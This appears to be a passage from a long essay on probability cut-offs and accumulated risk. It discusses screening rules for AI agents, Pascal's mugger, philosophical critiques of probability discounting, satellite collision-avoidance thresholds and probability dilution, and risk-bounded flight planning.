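Buffon's own example shows how a negligible risk accumulates. A man of 56 can sensibly ignore the risk of dying today. But even if his daily risk never rose, he would have a 3.6% chance of dying within a year and a 31% chance within ten, so he shouldn't put off writing a will.

### A cut-off for AI agents

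In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes protecting AI agents from manipulation by epsilon-screening, which deletes every outcome with a probability below some number ε before the agent compares its options. Without this cut-off, a stranger can get an agent to take an action that would lower its utility by 100 units. If the agent gives the stranger's promise a probability p of being true, any promised reward above 100/p will make it act, and the stranger loses nothing by making the promise.

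Razdan ties ε to the chance that the agent's own reasoning has failed completely, for example through a hardware fault or corrupted software. For a well-designed system, this might be 1 in 10 billion or less. Razdan argues that if a hypothesis is less probable than such a failure, apparent evidence for it more likely comes from the failure, so the agent should disregard the hypothesis.

This reasoning is more convincing for the mugger's threat than for rare accidents with a known frequency. An agent that seems to be watching magic should probably suspect its sensors. But if a valve sticks once in 100 billion uses, the agent's own unreliability is no reason to doubt that figure. The rule also sets a higher cut-off for less reliable agents, so the agents most prone to error may ignore the most dangers.

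Razdan expects critics to cite nuclear meltdowns as an objection, and replies that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than the cut-off and that separate safety analyses can handle the others. The preprint is a proposal without experiments, and Razdan leaves Markov decision processes (MDPs), partially observable MDPs and long horizons to future work. A hazard just under 1 in 10 billion per decision adds up to a 1% risk after about 100 million decisions. A single agent may never make that many, but a fleet making a billion decisions a day would do so in under two and a half hours.

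### A job with a one-in-a-million catch

A small MDP illustrates what screening can do over a long run. At each step, somebody offers the agent a job. Refusing pays nothing. Accepting pays 1, but carries a one-in-a-million chance of an absorbing loss of a billion (10⁹). The expected value of accepting once is

1 − (1/1,000,000) × 1,000,000,000 = 1 − 1,000 = −999,

so an agent that maximises expected value refuses. An agent that deletes outcomes rarer than 1 in 100,000 considers only the payment of 1, and accepts every time. After a million steps, it has a 63% chance of ruin. In the other 37% of runs it earns a million, but its average result is a loss of about 631 million.

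Planning further ahead doesn't help this agent. Let V_n be the highest expected total that the agent can get with n steps left, with V_0 = 0. With the true probabilities,

V_n = the larger of V_(n−1) and −999 + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × V_(n−1).

The first term is the value of refusing and the second is the value of accepting. Refusing always wins, so V_n is zero. After screening, the calculation becomes

V_n = the larger of V_(n−1) and 1 + V_(n−1),

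so accepting always wins and V_n equals n. The agent expects to earn a million from a million steps. However carefully it plans, it will not find the ruin, because the screening removed the ruin before the planning began.

### How much a deletion can hide

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Suppose that, for every state and action, screening removes outcomes with a combined probability of at most e and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Consider any policy running side by side in the real world and the screened model. At each step, the real world produces a removed outcome with probability at most e. If it doesn't, the next state has the same probabilities in both, so the two runs can move to the same state. The runs therefore stay identical until the first removed outcome, and they are still identical after T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T.

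It follows that, for any event that can happen within T steps, the probabilities in the real world and in the screened model differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ Te.

The right-hand inequality is an instance of the union bound. The job example reaches the bound exactly, because ruin has probability zero in the screened model and 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^T in the real world.

A designer can divide the permitted error among the steps, like a failure budget. But e is the combined probability of all the outcomes the agent ignores at a step, which can be much larger than the cut-off for each one, as with the thousand exempt chemicals. If an agent ignores 500 separate mishaps at every step, each with a probability of just under 1 in 100,000, e is about 0.5%.

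The bound also covers only probabilities. An error in a probability is multiplied by the stakes to give the error in expected payoff, which can be arbitrarily large if the stakes are unlimited. In the job example, deleting one chance in a million raises the expected payoff of a single step by 1,000, from −999 to +1.

### One mugger or a million

Repeated threats from one mugger are like repeated crossings of one footbridge, because they all depend on the same hidden fact. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the mugger has magical powers. If the mugger returns with a new threat every day for a million days and Pascal always refuses, Pascal's total risk of disaster is still at most one in a million. With a million different muggers, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of having powers, the risks would add up as they do across a million different bridges.

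Kosonen notes that even if a googolplex of people (a one followed by a googol of zeros) pay the mugger, the chance that any of them receives the reward also remains small.

A person who always refuses suffers one disaster on average in both cases, so an expected-value calculation treats them alike. With a single mugger, however, this average combines a tiny chance of a million disasters with a near certainty of none. A probability discounter can therefore consistently ignore the single mugger for a lifetime, but the same reasoning does not justify ignoring a million independent ones.

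This suggests that an agent can screen more safely by deleting a fixed hypothesis once, at the start of a run. The resulting error in any probability never exceeds the probability of that hypothesis, whereas deleting a new accident at every step adds a new error each time. A screening program that examines each threat in isolation can't distinguish these two kinds of deletion.

### Judging the whole plan

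In 2016 the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued that repeated choices pose a problem for probability discounters. Smith and Monton, according to Kosonen, replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. If the combined probability of the bad outcome is above the cut-off, the agent must not ignore that outcome in any of the choices. An agent that applied this rule to a million job offers would count the 63% risk and refuse them.

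The answer can change as the run goes on. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 and a run of 10,000 steps, accepting the same job every time carries a total risk of about 1%. This is ten times the cut-off, so the agent plans to refuse every time. It follows this plan until 1,000 steps are left, when the risk of accepting all the remaining jobs is 0.09995%, just under the cut-off. If the agent reconsiders at that point, it ignores the risk and abandons its plan, although neither the job nor the danger has changed. It then takes on an expected loss of about a million for a gain of at most 1,000.

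So far the agent has compared only two plans, always accepting and always refusing. If it can also accept some jobs and refuse others, the plan that looks best at the start is to accept 1,000 jobs, the largest number with a total risk below the cut-off. But if it survives those and reconsiders, the risk from another 1,000 is also below the cut-off, so it accepts them too. By continuing to replan this way, the agent accepts all 10,000 jobs and runs the full 1% risk. Over a million steps, the total risk is again 63%.

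An agent can do better by predicting its own behaviour, which theorists call sophisticated choice. It works backwards from the end of the run and realises that it will accept the last 1,000 jobs. Accepting any earlier job would bring the total risk above the cut-off, so it refuses them all. This keeps the total risk below 1 in 1,000 here, but it requires a known end point. As Thoma (2019) notes in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, an agent can't reason backwards from its last choice if it never knows which choice will be the last. Another option is to give the agent a failure budget that shrinks with each risk it takes and isn't reset when it survives.

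### Refusing to reconsider

Some philosophers recommend resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and follows it unless something unexpected happens. In the first version of the job example, a resolute agent refuses all 10,000 jobs, including the last 1,000.

The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on its past. If an engineer switches on an identical agent with only 1,000 steps left, the new agent accepts every job while the old one refuses them all, although both face the same future. Critics of resolute choice argue that only the future should matter. The resolute agent makes the better choice here, but Kosonen describes cases where resoluteness leads to a terrible one.

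Kosonen aims this argument at the more careful forms of probability discounting, which avoid some obvious faults of the simple cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that ignoring improbable outcomes makes too much depend on how someone describes them. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible cut-off, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. An agent that listed these ways separately would ignore them all.

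The simple cut-off can also favour the worse of two options, as it did with the playground paints. In an example from Kosonen, one lottery has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100, and the other has a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. Otherwise they pay nothing. The second is better because it moves one percentage point of probability from the $10 prize to the $100 prize. With a cut-off of 3%, though, an agent ignores the $100 prize in both lotteries, and values the first at about $5.05 and the second at $5.

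Tail discounting fixes both faults. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the cut-off from each end, and averages the rest. It uses the ordinary expected value only to break ties. In the example, both lotteries are then worth about $5.11, and the agent prefers the second on the tie-break.

### Paying to keep a bad gamble

Tail discounting still leaves an agent open to a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for a thing they could have kept for free. Kosonen (who later published the argument as *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024)) uses these three prospects:

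- A pays nothing for certain.
- B has a 50% chance of gaining $1 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000.
- C pays $1 for certain.

Everyone should prefer A to B. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting C and a 2% chance of getting B. This mixture has only a 1% chance of the million-dollar loss. If the agent uses tail discounting with a 1% cut-off, it removes the loss and values the mixture at $1. If A replaces B, the agent values the new mixture at about 99 cents. It therefore prefers the mixture containing B, although it prefers A to B in a direct comparison. This violates the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect.

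The exploiter first gives the agent the mixture containing B and offers to let it exchange B for A at no charge if B comes up. Before the draw, the exploiter also offers to cancel this right for half a cent. The agent knows that it would use the right, which would in effect turn its mixture into the one containing A. It prefers the one containing B, so it pays. It has spent half a cent to give up a free way to avoid a 50% chance of losing a million dollars. It could have had the same gamble for nothing by turning down both offers.

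A resolute agent can avoid the fee by planning to turn down both offers. But if B comes up, it must refuse to exchange B for A and accept an even chance of losing a million dollars for a possible $1. A defender of resolute choice could answer that a good plan sometimes requires acts that look unreasonable in isolation, but Kosonen replies that this one is unreasonable even for a resolute agent, especially as the loss could be arbitrarily large. Resolution helped in the job example because the original plan took the danger into account, whereas the plan here came from a calculation that left it out.

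Choosing without regard to future decisions doesn't solve the problem either. Kosonen imagines an agent with a cut-off just below 1% and a series of gambles, each available only to someone who has won the one before. The first offers a 1% chance of $10 and otherwise costs one cent. The second offers a 1% chance of $10,000 and otherwise costs $10, and the third offers a 1% chance of $10 million and otherwise costs $10,000. Both outcomes of each gamble are likely enough for the agent to consider, so it accepts every gamble it is offered. Yet its chance of winning all three is one in a million, far below the cut-off that was meant to stop it from pursuing such unlikely outcomes.

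### How many future choices to count

Thoma explains why a resolute agent can't just consider one decision at a time. She argues against risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes, but part of her argument also applies to probability discounting.

She begins with a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson, who refused a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected profit of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss. Risk-weighted theory seems to explain both answers. With one standard setting for caution, a single bet is worth −$25 and a hundred together are worth about $4,005.

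But suppose the colleague receives one offer a day for a hundred days. He refuses every bet if he treats each day separately, and so misses a nearly certain profit. If he is resolute and considers all hundred days together, he accepts every bet. Thoma argues that a rational agent should try to choose as it would if it considered all its relevant future decisions. Over a lifetime of small gambles, a resolute agent behaves much like an expected utility maximiser. If people may instead decide how far ahead to look, almost any pattern of choices can count as rational under the theory.

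A resolute probability discounter has a similar problem. As it counts more future decisions, the combined probability of repeated accidents rises, and once that probability passes the cut-off, the agent can no longer ignore them. It can still ignore a single mugger's repeated threats, because they all depend on one fact. But if the agent may choose its own horizon, it can choose whether to count the risk of the job by looking 10,000 steps ahead or only 1,000.

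### Many agents and one asteroid

The same difficulty arises when many agents each make a single decision. In Kosonen's Asteroid case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one has a small downside. If each operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits.

Kosonen doesn't specify the numbers, but suppose there are 10,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of success, and every operator ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. If all of them tried, the chance of saving the Earth would be over 99%, but none of them tries. Each operator is right that one attempt would probably make no difference, yet together their decisions lead to a result that nobody would choose, as with Lundgren and Stefánsson's districts.

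One solution is for each operator to consider what the whole group can achieve. Kosonen calls this collective difference-making and finds problems with it. The operators have to know who belongs to the group and what choices the others face. If intelligent beings on distant planets count, the right decision on Earth may depend on how many asteroids are heading for those planets. If the group is large enough, its members may hardly ever be entitled to ignore an improbable outcome.

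Kosonen also considers evidential decision theory, under which agents judge an action partly by what it indicates, including about other people's choices. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to try is evidence that the others will try too, so the chance of success given that decision is no longer tiny. This reasoning doesn't help when the operators' choices are largely unrelated.

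### Planning without a cut-off

An agent that maximises expected value doesn't need a cut-off to act sensibly in the job example. Accepting has an immediate expected loss of 999 however many steps remain, so the agent always refuses and never has to abandon a plan.

Such an agent can even look cautious without any special dislike of risk. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studied planners that maximise expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards, in worlds where the run ends if their wealth falls to zero. In one case, a safe action gains 1 unit, while a risky action gains 24 with probability 65% and loses 30 with probability 35%. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, so a planner that looked only one step ahead would always choose it. Chen's planner chooses the safe action at the 30 wealth levels nearest to zero,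 where a single loss would end the run, and the risky action at higher levels.

The behaviour reverses when both actions lose wealth on average. In another case, the safe action always loses 16, while the risky action gains 30 with probability 40% and loses 50 with probability 60%, an average loss of 18. When wealth is within 16 units of zero, the safe action leads to immediate catastrophe, so the planner gambles, since a win at least postpones it. In all 69 declining worlds that Chen tested, the planner gambled in the states nearest to catastrophe.

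The chances of loss in these two cases are large, so the cases provide little direct evidence about one-in-a-million threats. They do illustrate how a cut-off can remove a reason for care. The planner becomes careful near the boundary because its calculation includes the consequences of ruin, and a cut-off would exclude those consequences if the chance of ruin were small enough.

However, maximising expected value does not guarantee a low total risk. If the job paid 2,000 per step instead of 1, the expected gain from each step would be 1,000, so the agent would keep accepting and have a 63% chance of ruin over a million steps. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs an explicit limit on the total risk.

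### How cryptographers define "negligible"

Cryptographers also have to allow for repetition, because an attacker can make many attempts to break a code. Their definition of a negligible probability takes this into account from the start. Let μ(n) be an attacker's chance of success when the security setting is n, for example when a secret key is n bits long. The function μ is negligible if, for every positive number c,

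μ(n) < 1/n^c for all sufficiently large n.

A negligible chance μ(n) eventually falls below one over any power of n. Suppose the attacker makes at most n^k attempts, for some fixed k. By the union bound, the total chance of success is at most n^k × μ(n). For any c, μ(n) is eventually below 1/n^(c+k), so the total is eventually below 1/n^c. The total is therefore negligible for any number of attempts that grows no faster than a power of n.

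For instance, the chance of guessing a random 128-bit key in one attempt is 1 in 2¹²⁸. An attacker who makes 128³ guesses, or about 2.1 million, still has a chance of only about 6 in 10³³. The protection fails against an attacker who can try all 2¹²⁸ keys.

By this standard, no fixed positive probability is negligible, not even Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion. The definition concerns how quickly a risk shrinks as designers raise the security setting. For example, adding one bit to a key halves the chance of guessing it. Meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that any particular key length is safe, so an engineer still has to multiply the chance of success per attempt by the number of attempts the attacker can make.

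### The price of having no cut-off

An agent that avoids these problems by rejecting every cut-off and simply maximising expected value can give up a good outcome for a tiny chance of a better one. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which a dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

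If every additional happy year has the same value, each exchange raises the expected value almost tenfold, so an expected-value maximiser accepts them all. The same agent would also exchange the first ticket for the last one in a single step, so short-sightedness doesn't explain its choices.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

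- It is reckless, recommending that people give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid, so that in some cases no increase in a reward, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- It is non-transitive, allowing one option to be better than a second and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

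The long-run argument for maximising expected value doesn't always support the reckless agent. When people repeat a gamble many times, their average result tends to come close to its expected value, but only if there are enough repetitions for the rare outcome to occur. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers humanity a flip of a biased coin every fifty years. Tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, and heads creates an unimaginably large number of happy planets. The prize is so large that accepting maximises expected value each time, so humanity accepts every offer. But the chance of even one head in all 20 million flips is less than one in a googolplex, so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

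Timidity also has odd results. Suppose a timid theory holds that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. If the first option instead saved 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it works, and 999 in the other 1%, it would seem clearly better. Raising the larger number to 100,000 and lowering the smaller one to 998 also seems better. After 1,000 such changes, the smaller number is zero, and the option has become a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people. If each change was an improvement, the final option must be better than the original, which the theory denies.

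Probability discounting is timid, but it prevents little of the recklessness in the devil's game. An agent with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would accept 6,904 exchanges before stopping, by which point it would have a 99.9% chance of dying that night. With Monton's cut-off, it would accept more than 35,000.

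## Satellite collision avoidance: a threshold for each close approach

Thousands of satellites share low Earth orbit with a larger amount of debris, and each collision adds fragments that endanger other satellites. Operators can't dodge everything that passes within a few kilometres. Every day, they estimate the probability of a collision for each close approach and move the satellite only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

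### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

The US military tracks satellites and debris and keeps a catalogue of their orbits. NASA's handbook for satellite operators (2026) explains how to use it. Software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the satellite's predicted path and lists every object that enters it. For each of these close approaches, analysts estimate the miss distance, which is how close the two objects will come, and how wrong that estimate could be. From these figures and the objects' sizes, they compute the probability of a collision. NASA recommends a manoeuvre if this probability is above 1 in 10,000 when the operator has to decide. More cautious missions can use a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

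Early operators had only the predicted miss distance. A predicted miss of 200 metres is safe if the prediction is accurate to within ten metres, but alarming if it could be off by 200. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) recalls that judging by distance alone caused so many needless manoeuvres that operators assessed collision risk only in special circumstances. The Space Shuttle programme then introduced the collision probability.

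NASA wants a manoeuvre to reduce the probability of collision to about 3.2 in a million, without raising the probability for any other close approach above 1 in 10,000. An operator who acts days ahead needs only a small manoeuvre. Waiting allows better tracking, which often shows that no manoeuvre is needed, but any that is still necessary will be larger and more disruptive.

NASA defends the 1 in 10,000 figure by citing experience. The industry has broadly converged on it, and it has kept a sustainable balance between safety and interruptions to missions.

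### Starlink's stricter threshold

SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites now use a much lower threshold. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) gives a threshold of 1 in 100,000. SpaceX (2026) reported 3 in 10 million, about 330 times stricter than NASA's, in a July 2026 report to the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the fleet. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, an annual rate of about 36 for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one.

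Starlink's six-month count of collision-avoidance maneuvers rose from 50,666 in late 2024 to 144,404 in the six months to May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). But SpaceX also lowered its threshold for maneuvering, so the rise is weak evidence that the orbits have become more dangerous, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

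The Space.com headline *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* is misleading for a similar reason. The article reports over 355,000 manoeuvres in a year. If each had avoided a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented about a tenth of one collision. Some of the approaches were surely much riskier, but nearly all 355,000 would have ended in a miss without a manoeuvre.

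A stricter threshold raises the number of manoeuvres less than proportionally. Hejduk and Snow examined NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023 and found that a satellite flying at 350 to 500 km had about eight approaches a year with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000. Starlink satellites average about 42 manoeuvres a year each, roughly five times that number, at a threshold 330 times lower. The comparison is rough because the satellites, traffic and tracking quality all differ.

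### What the threshold leaves behind

Suppose an operator follows NASA's guidance and ignores 1,000 approaches, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of collision. If the approaches are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 4.9%, nearly 500 times the threshold.

Most ignored approaches have a collision probability far below the threshold. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, found that the great majority of approaches on the screening lists had a probability that their software could not distinguish from zero. Multiplying the threshold by the number of ignored approaches can therefore give a bound far above the actual risk. If 10,000 satellites each ignore 1,000 approaches a year, the bound is 1,000 collisions a year at NASA's threshold and three at SpaceX's. To find its actual risk, an operator has to add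 up the probabilities it computed for the approaches it ignored.

The total also has to include the risk that remains after each manoeuvre. NASA's target for that remaining risk, 3.2 in a million, keeps the total low for a satellite that manoeuvres eight times a year. But a fleet that made 207,152 manoeuvres in six months, and left that much risk after each, would average 0.66 collisions over that period.

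### Limiting the risk of a whole fleet

An operator can lower the threshold as its fleet grows. If the number of satellites doubles and each has as many close approaches as before, halving the threshold keeps the upper bound on the total risk the same, as with any failure budget divided among more steps.

A stricter threshold means more manoeuvres. According to *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, routine avoidance uses little energy and keeps the satellite in its usual orbit, while emergency manoeuvres use more fuel and interrupt the mission. At low altitudes, operators can often avoid a close approach by adjusting a manoeuvre they would have made anyway to maintain their orbit. Every change of path also creates work for the operators of nearby satellites. If two operators respond to the same approach without telling each other, their manoeuvres can cause a collision,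 so NASA asks them to agree on which satellite will move.

When an operator faces more close approaches than it can handle, NASA suggests a threshold ten times looser for those in which a collision would produce little debris. This is sensible triage, but it relaxes the rule when there are more ignored risks to add up.

Another option is to cap the risk over each satellite's lifetime. Hall (2019), in *Determining Appropriate Risk Remediation Thresholds from Empirical Conjunction Data*, derives the threshold for a single approach from the cumulative collision probability over a mission. The result varies with the length of the mission, the size of the satellite and how late its operator can commit to a manoeuvre. Hejduk and Snow describe a simple way to estimate the lifetime risk:

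lifetime risk = (1 − D) × F.

Here F is the chance that a tracked object would hit the satellite if the satellite never manoeuvred, and D is the share of impending collisions that the operator's rule would detect. With F at 4 in 10,000 and D at 90%, the lifetime risk is 4 in 100,000, assuming the manoeuvres work.

That is a small risk for one satellite, but across 10,000 satellites it amounts to 0.4 collisions on average, or about a 33% chance of at least one. So the cap, like the threshold, has to become stricter as the fleet grows.

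Official guidance mostly treats accounting for aggregate risk as optional. NASA allows operators to plan around the combined risk of all their upcoming encounters, but generally considers it acceptable to address only the one that exceeds the threshold. The international standards body ISO (2021) covers cumulative probability in its technical report on avoiding collisions. *A simplified engineering algorithm for collision risk assessment and classification* (2026) criticizes current debris guidelines for not limiting how much a constellation adds to collision risk over its lifetime. It proposes that operators of large fleets of cheap satellites in crowded orbits either commit to a safeguard, such as debris removal, or accept a cap on the fleet's summed risk.

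A cap of this kind would also cover satellites that can no longer manoeuvre. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) warns that this will be true of many satellites awaiting disposal under the existing 5-year and 25-year rules. It estimates how large a constellation can grow before it threatens the stability of its orbital environment, and finds that nine of the 16 constellations it examined, including one with only 528 satellites, are too large even with good operating practices.

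### When worse tracking lowers the probability

All these totals assume that the computed probabilities are a good guide to danger. But a probability can be low either because the operator knows the objects will miss or because the operator hardly knows where they are.

Take two objects with a combined radius R of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance d of 200 metres. They pass each other in a plane at right angles to their relative motion. Suppose that the error in their predicted separation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s in every direction across this plane. The objects collide if their true separation falls inside a disc of radius R. When s is much larger than R, the probability density is nearly constant over the disc, at exp(−d²/2s²) / (2πs²). Multiplying this by the disc's area, πR², gives

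P = (R²/2s²) × exp(−d²/2s²).

| Tracking error (s) | Computed probability | Manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 in a million | No |
| 141 m | 9 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 500 m | 2 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 2 km | 1 in 80,000 | No |

As s grows, the exponential term rises because a hit becomes more consistent with a predicted miss of 200 metres, but the term R²/2s² falls because the possible positions spread over a larger area, so less of the probability falls on the disc. The computed probability peaks when s equals d/√2, which is 141 metres here. Beyond that point, worse tracking lowers the computed probability, which engineers call probability dilution.

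If s exceeds 707 metres, even a predicted direct hit has a computed probability below 1 in 10,000, so no prediction can trigger a manoeuvre at NASA's threshold. SpaceX's stricter threshold can still trigger manoeuvres when tracking is much worse, but not once s exceeds about 13 km.

Overconfidence about tracking can also hide a danger. SpaceX complains that some other operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties for their satellites. If the true error is 141 metres and an operator reports 50, the computed collision probability drops from 9 in 10,000 to 7 in a million. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that NASA and the Defense Department can compute different values for the same approach because they use different data, and that neither value is wrong.

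### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that dilution is a symptom of a deeper fault. They ask how often a threshold would flag a collision that was going to happen.

The calculation is short for a direct hit in the circular model above. Tracking error makes the predicted miss distance D vary, and exp(−D²/2s²) is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The operator moves the satellite if R²/2s² times this value exceeds the threshold T, so the chance of catching the collision is

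1 − 2Ts²/R²,

or zero if that is negative. With R at 10 metres and NASA's threshold, the operator would catch 96% of direct hits when s is 141 metres, half of them when s is 500 metres, and none beyond 707. With SpaceX's threshold, it would still catch about 98% at 2 km.

Balch and colleagues used a looser threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, above which NASA's analysts at the time treated an approach as high risk. The detection rate for direct hits was 91.2% when the tracking error was ten times the combined radius, 64.8% at twenty times, and zero beyond about 34 times. Tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres, so the detection rate for a satellite a few metres across can easily be zero. To keep the rate constant, the operator would need a different threshold for every approach.

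The false confidence theorem generalises this to methods that express inferences from data about an unknown quantity as an ordinary continuous probability distribution. For any confidence level and any frequency, both below 100%, and whatever the quantity's true value, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method will assign at least that much confidence at least that often.

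The proof for 99% confidence uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution almost always gives it less than 1% probability. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" is false, but the method almost always gives it more than 99% probability.

Anyone can construct such a statement, but usually nobody would care about it. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They do for satellites, because one such statement is "the objects will miss", which means that their true separation lies outside a disc 10 metres in radius. When s is 2 km, the operator will compute a probability of more than 99.998% that the objects will miss, regardless of the tracking data and even if the objects are about to collide.

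### Moving whenever a collision is plausible

Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a stated confidence. The operator moves the satellite if the ellipsoids overlap or come within the objects' combined radius of each other. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations in each direction contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the two ellipsoids doesn't contain its object's true position is at most 0.227%. If the stated errors are accurate, the operator will therefore miss at most 0.227% of impending collisions, however poor the tracking is.

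This bound applies to each approach separately, and added over 1,000 approaches it exceeds 100%. That total is very pessimistic because it allows for every approach being a collision course. To guarantee a total risk of at most 1% over 1,000 approaches using this bound alone, the ellipsoids would have to extend about 5.2 standard deviations.

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) offers a related method, which measures how surprising the prediction would be if the objects were going to collide. For a direct hit, the chance that tracking error produces a predicted miss of at least d is exp(−d²/2s²). In the 200-metre example, this is 0.03% when s is 50 metres, 37% at 141 metres and 99.5% at 2 km. The operator can therefore rule out a direct hit only when tracking is good, so the method avoids dilution.

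Cunen and colleagues simulated two objects on course to barely touch. As the tracking got worse, the usual calculation gave more and more confidence in a miss. Their own method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of cases. They argue that the flaw in the usual calculation is especially serious when operators use the calculation repeatedly.

Both remedies would require frequent manoeuvres, because a collision is often plausible. Suppose an operator moves unless a direct hit would produce so large a predicted miss less than 5% of the time. With s at 2 km, the operator would have to avoid every object predicted to pass within 4.9 km. Hejduk and Snow applied a three-standard-deviation version of the ellipsoid test to NASA's records. At altitudes of 350 to 500 km, it would have required about 248 manoeuvres per satellite each year, compared with eight under the usual rule.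 At 600 to 800 km, it would have required 75 instead of one. They judge that operators would not, and perhaps could not, manoeuvre this often.

The engineer Salvatore Alfano proposed a compromise: use the highest collision probability that any size of tracking error could produce. In the example, an operator with an error of 2 km would use 9 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 80,000, and would move the satellite. Hejduk and colleagues tested this rule on about 11,000 approaches to twelve NASA satellites. One day before closest approach, 33 required a manoeuvre under the usual rule, 75 under Alfano's and 335 under an ellipsoid test. However, better tracking usually changes the predicted miss distance as well as the error, so Alfano's figure isn't a true maximum.

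### A correct probability and a missed collision

Hejduk and colleagues defend the usual calculation by comparing satellites to cars in a large car park. If all anyone knows is that two cars are somewhere in it, the cars are probably not next to each other, even though nobody has evidence that they are far apart. Hejduk and colleagues accept that a diluted probability doesn't certify that a satellite is safe, but they don't think ignorance is a reason to move the satellite. They recommend treating a low probability the same way whatever the quality of the tracking.

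This reply is compatible with the false confidence theorem because the two concern different questions. If 80,000 approaches all looked like the 2 km example and the computed probability were accurate, about one would end in a collision. An operator who ignored any particular approach would almost certainly be right. But an operator following the usual rule would ignore all of them and so miss the one collision, as Balch and colleagues warn. Preventing it by manoeuvres alone would require a manoeuvre at each of the 80,000 approaches.

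The usual calculation of collision probability is accurate only if the error estimates are accurate and every true separation was equally likely before any tracking. The second assumption is reasonable for unrelated objects that cross paths by chance, but less so for satellites whose operators have arranged their orbits to keep them apart.

If the assumptions hold, the total risk remains despite dilution. Good tracking concentrates most of it in a few high-probability approaches, which the operator can avoid, while poor tracking spreads the same risk over many approaches that are all below the threshold. Together, the 80,000 ignored approaches have a 63% chance of producing at least one collision. An operator who added up the ignored probabilities would notice this risk.

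Hejduk and Snow also argue that operators already accept the danger from untracked debris, so they have little reason to make large manoeuvres to avoid a tracked object whose position is barely known. In one NASA model, low Earth orbit holds about 300,000 objects larger than a centimetre, which is big enough to disable a satellite, and only about 25,000 of them are tracked. The argument is weaker than it looks, because unavoidable dangers don't reduce the value of avoiding a collision.

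Their better argument is that a manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the mission and, if based on bad data, may make a collision more likely. Balch and colleagues themselves recommend gathering more tracking data before moving the satellite, if there is time. Accurate enough tracking would bring the collision probability close to zero for nearly all of the 80,000 approaches, and would raise it above the threshold for the one real collision while the satellite could still move.

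## Planning a whole flight under one failure budget

Satellite operators mostly judge one close approach at a time and add up the risks afterwards, if at all. With a planner for a single vehicle, the user can instead start by setting the largest acceptable probability of failure for the whole trip. The software then looks for the most efficient route within that limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013) presents such a planner, called p-Sulu.

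The leading example is an automated air taxi from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts. The passenger wants to spend a few minutes over a scenic area and land on time, with at most a 0.001% chance of straying into a storm or a no-fly zone. Different failures can have different limits. In one test, the taxi could have up to a 10% chance of missing the scenic area, but at most a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone.

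### Turning one limit into many margins

Wind and control errors push the vehicle off its planned path, so p-Sulu models the vehicle's position at each step as a normal distribution around the planned point. The probability that the vehicle stays clear of every obstacle at every step depends on all the steps jointly, and no simple formula gives it.

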